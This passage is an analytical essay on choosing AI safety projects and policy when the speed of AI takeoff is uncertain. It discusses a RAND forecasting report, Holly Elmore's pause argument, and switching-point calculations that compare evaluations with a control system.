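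It also matters what people are pessimistic about. In another example from the paper, Catalina can befriend politicians before a close election, and her later influence for good depends on how well she knows the winners. Befriending both parties guarantees her the same influence whoever wins. But if she is worried about how badly the country might do, she should concentrate on the party that would govern worse. By the same reasoning, someone worried about the worst outcome for the world might concentrate on fast takeoff, as in the table above, instead of on work that helps equally at both speeds.

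Unknown odds also don't justify playing safe when people can divide the work. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and somebody will draw one. If one person bets on red and another on black, neither knows their own chance of winning, but exactly one of them will win. Greaves and colleagues show that when the prize is lives saved, both people may instead choose bets with known odds and a slightly smaller prize, and save fewer lives as a result. Similarly, if one funder prepares for fast takeoff and another for gradual, somebody will have prepared for the takeoff that happens, even if neither funder knows the odds.

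A better defence of general projects is that changing course takes time. Suppose a researcher loses six months with every change of project. Three changes in four years would leave only 30 of the 48 months, or 62.5%, for research. A general project that achieves 30% less per year would then do more good overall, even if each new project was the best available at the time. But a single change uses up only an eighth of the four years, so changing projects can still be worthwhile if the researcher doesn't do it with every new forecast.

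### RAND's investments for every scenario

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply this way of thinking to AI policy in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report on how governments, companies and funders should plan without knowing when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The report's recommendations are mostly about timelines, so they apply only partly to how long takeoff lasts.

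Sarma and colleagues give the case for and against planning around an early date. The case for it is that if AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe, whereas if it arrives in 2050, early preparation will still have produced useful expertise and institutions. The case against it is that precaution takes money from present problems, and bad regulation can favour large companies and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. They also warn that people could use the possibility of catastrophe to defend almost any amount of spending on precautions.

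The report says the answer lies in finding actions with value across scenarios, "not in choosing between these positions." For governments, these include building technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capability trends, and forums for international coordination. It says these investments should be priorities whatever people believe about timelines.

On its own, this looks like the reluctance to choose that critics complain about. The chapter on strategy doesn't rank these investments or say what to cut to fund them. "Value across scenarios" could justify almost any budget, just as the possibility of catastrophe could.

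Sarma and colleagues also concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready if AI arrives on the earliest credible dates. An evaluation institute that takes five years to build does little good if AI arrives in two. They acknowledge that no single reading of the evidence supports their whole agenda, but argue, reasonably, that the investments are still valuable as a portfolio. However, a portfolio can cover every date and still leave an agency unsure which part to fund.

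Elsewhere, the report does choose. It advises governments to base security measures on the shorter plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be much worse than building an evaluation system too early. It recommends steady support for AI research and infrastructure, partly because stopping and starting is expensive. It says help for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, as long as governments build the systems to deliver it beforehand. Each of these recommendations could turn out to be wrong, which makes them more specific than "prepare for everything".

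The report also proposes triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on the assumptions behind longer timelines.

Whether the second trigger has been met depends on how it is defined. Anthropic passed 50% months ago if the measure is AI's share of its approved code, but it is about halfway there if the measure is the share of research that AI completes with only high-level supervision. The other trigger was hard to check for much of the year because METR's main public tests had become too easy.

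Sarma and colleagues do not want the triggers to set off automatic responses. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that people expected to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances.

That is sensible advice for a gradual takeoff, but in a ten-week takeoff, a four-week reassessment would take 40% of the time. The lack of response to past milestones is also weak evidence against committing in advance, because it may show only that hardly anybody had committed to anything. A compromise would be to agree in advance on a temporary response, such as holding back the next model for two weeks while people decide what to do.

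Sarma and colleagues disclose that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the primary drafting, while people directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. Companies train such models partly on human approval, which may encourage conclusions that nobody objects to. A resolution that spares everyone a choice therefore deserves extra scrutiny, although the models' involvement doesn't make it wrong.

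### A plan that ignores the forecasts

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, makes a bolder case for robustness. She wants an indefinite pause in the development of frontier AI models until it is safe to continue. She argues that people with a strong plan can ignore most changes in forecasts of when AI will arrive. She thinks a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

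Elmore is right about one common mistake. People often treat the median date in a forecast as a deadline and assume that only work finished by then will count, although half of the probability lies after that date. She says she has seen people abandon promising projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for quicker ones that turn out worse. She gives no figures, but the loss is plausible given how long it takes to change projects.

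One person who replied agreed about median dates but doubted that people already know what needs doing. They said better forecasts could help people decide, and had also persuaded people in government to take AI seriously. Elmore thought forecasts were a poor way to persuade people, because they cause panic and invite quibbling about dates. Both could be right, since a forecast that does little to persuade the public may still help an official decide which project to start.

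The weak point in Elmore's argument is that a plan can be insensitive to forecasts without being good. In the commenter's example, the plan with a 5% chance of success at either speed is completely insensitive to forecasts, but it is one-eighth as likely to work as its rival. To show that a pause campaign is usefully robust, Elmore would have to show that it does more good than the alternatives across the plausible dates, which depends mostly on how likely the campaign is to succeed.

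A pause campaign's chance of success may also depend on takeoff speed, which Elmore's argument about dates doesn't cover. A pause already in force would help whether the takeoff it held back was going to be fast or gradual. But if most people would support a pause only after AI had done visible harm, a gradual takeoff would give campaigners years of opportunities and a fast one hardly any.

Elmore is making a choice, though, because a pause would mean opposing a powerful industry and postponing whatever good new models might do. A campaigner who concludes that her own campaign is the robust option invites Lewis's suspicion, but her argument still has to be judged on its merits.

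Lewis is suspicious of people who don't change their plans when they learn something important, while Elmore is suspicious of people who keep changing them. Which warning applies depends on whether the new information is enough to make another project the better choice. Suppose a researcher's current project is the best choice as long as fast takeoff has less than a 40% chance. If new evidence raises that chance from 20% to 30%, the researcher is right to carry on. If it rises to 60% and the researcher still carries on, calling the project robust is probably an excuse for not switching.

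### Testing a claim of robustness

Robustness is harder to use as an excuse when a funder has to answer four questions: where does the work do worst, what could the same money have done instead, what probability would change the choice, and what should lose funding? Sarma and colleagues say the ability to evaluate AI systems should be a priority whatever people believe about timelines. A funder might be tempted to say the same about takeoff speed, and the four questions could be used to test that claim.

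Evaluations do worst in a fast takeoff, especially one with a large capability jump. In the earlier example, even a perfect test had only a 22% chance of giving enough warning when a model became dangerous within six weeks. Anyone who calls evaluations robust should be able to name this weakness without prompting, and people who can't name a bad scenario for their work probably haven't looked for one.

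The fair comparison is with the best other use of the same people and money, not with doing nothing. Suppose the alternative is to build and test a control system before takeoff, with the following payoffs, again invented.

| Project | Payoff if fast | Payoff if gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1 | 6 |
| Control system | 4 | 3 |

If *p* is the probability of fast takeoff, evaluations are worth 6 − 5*p* and the control system is worth 3 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 50%. A funder who puts *p* between 10% and 40% can choose evaluations without settling on a number. If the range is 30% to 70%, the better choice depends on where *p* falls within it, and the funder should stop claiming that evaluations are the right priority whatever one believes about takeoff.

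The switching point also shows which questions are worth arguing about. If evaluators worked faster and raised the payoff of evaluations in a fast takeoff from 1 to 2, evaluations would be the better choice until the chance of a fast takeoff reached 60%. If companies would build most of the same tests anyway in a gradual takeoff, reducing the payoff there to 4, the switching point would fall to 25%. A funder who only called evaluations robust would have no reason to investigate either possibility.

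Finally, making one kind of research a priority means little unless something else gets less money. On evaluations, Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and they recommend tests that change regularly or stay secret rather than a search for one definitive benchmark. A funder who agreed could plausibly stop paying for fixed public tests of abilities that models almost have.

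Researchers should also say when they would abandon their work. In Lempert's climate study, the technology subsidy ended permanently once the technology reached a large enough market share, or if it had not reached a minimum share after a set number of years. Similarly, an evaluation team could stop running a test and move its people to a faster one if, twice in a row, the results arrived after the developer had finished a more capable model.
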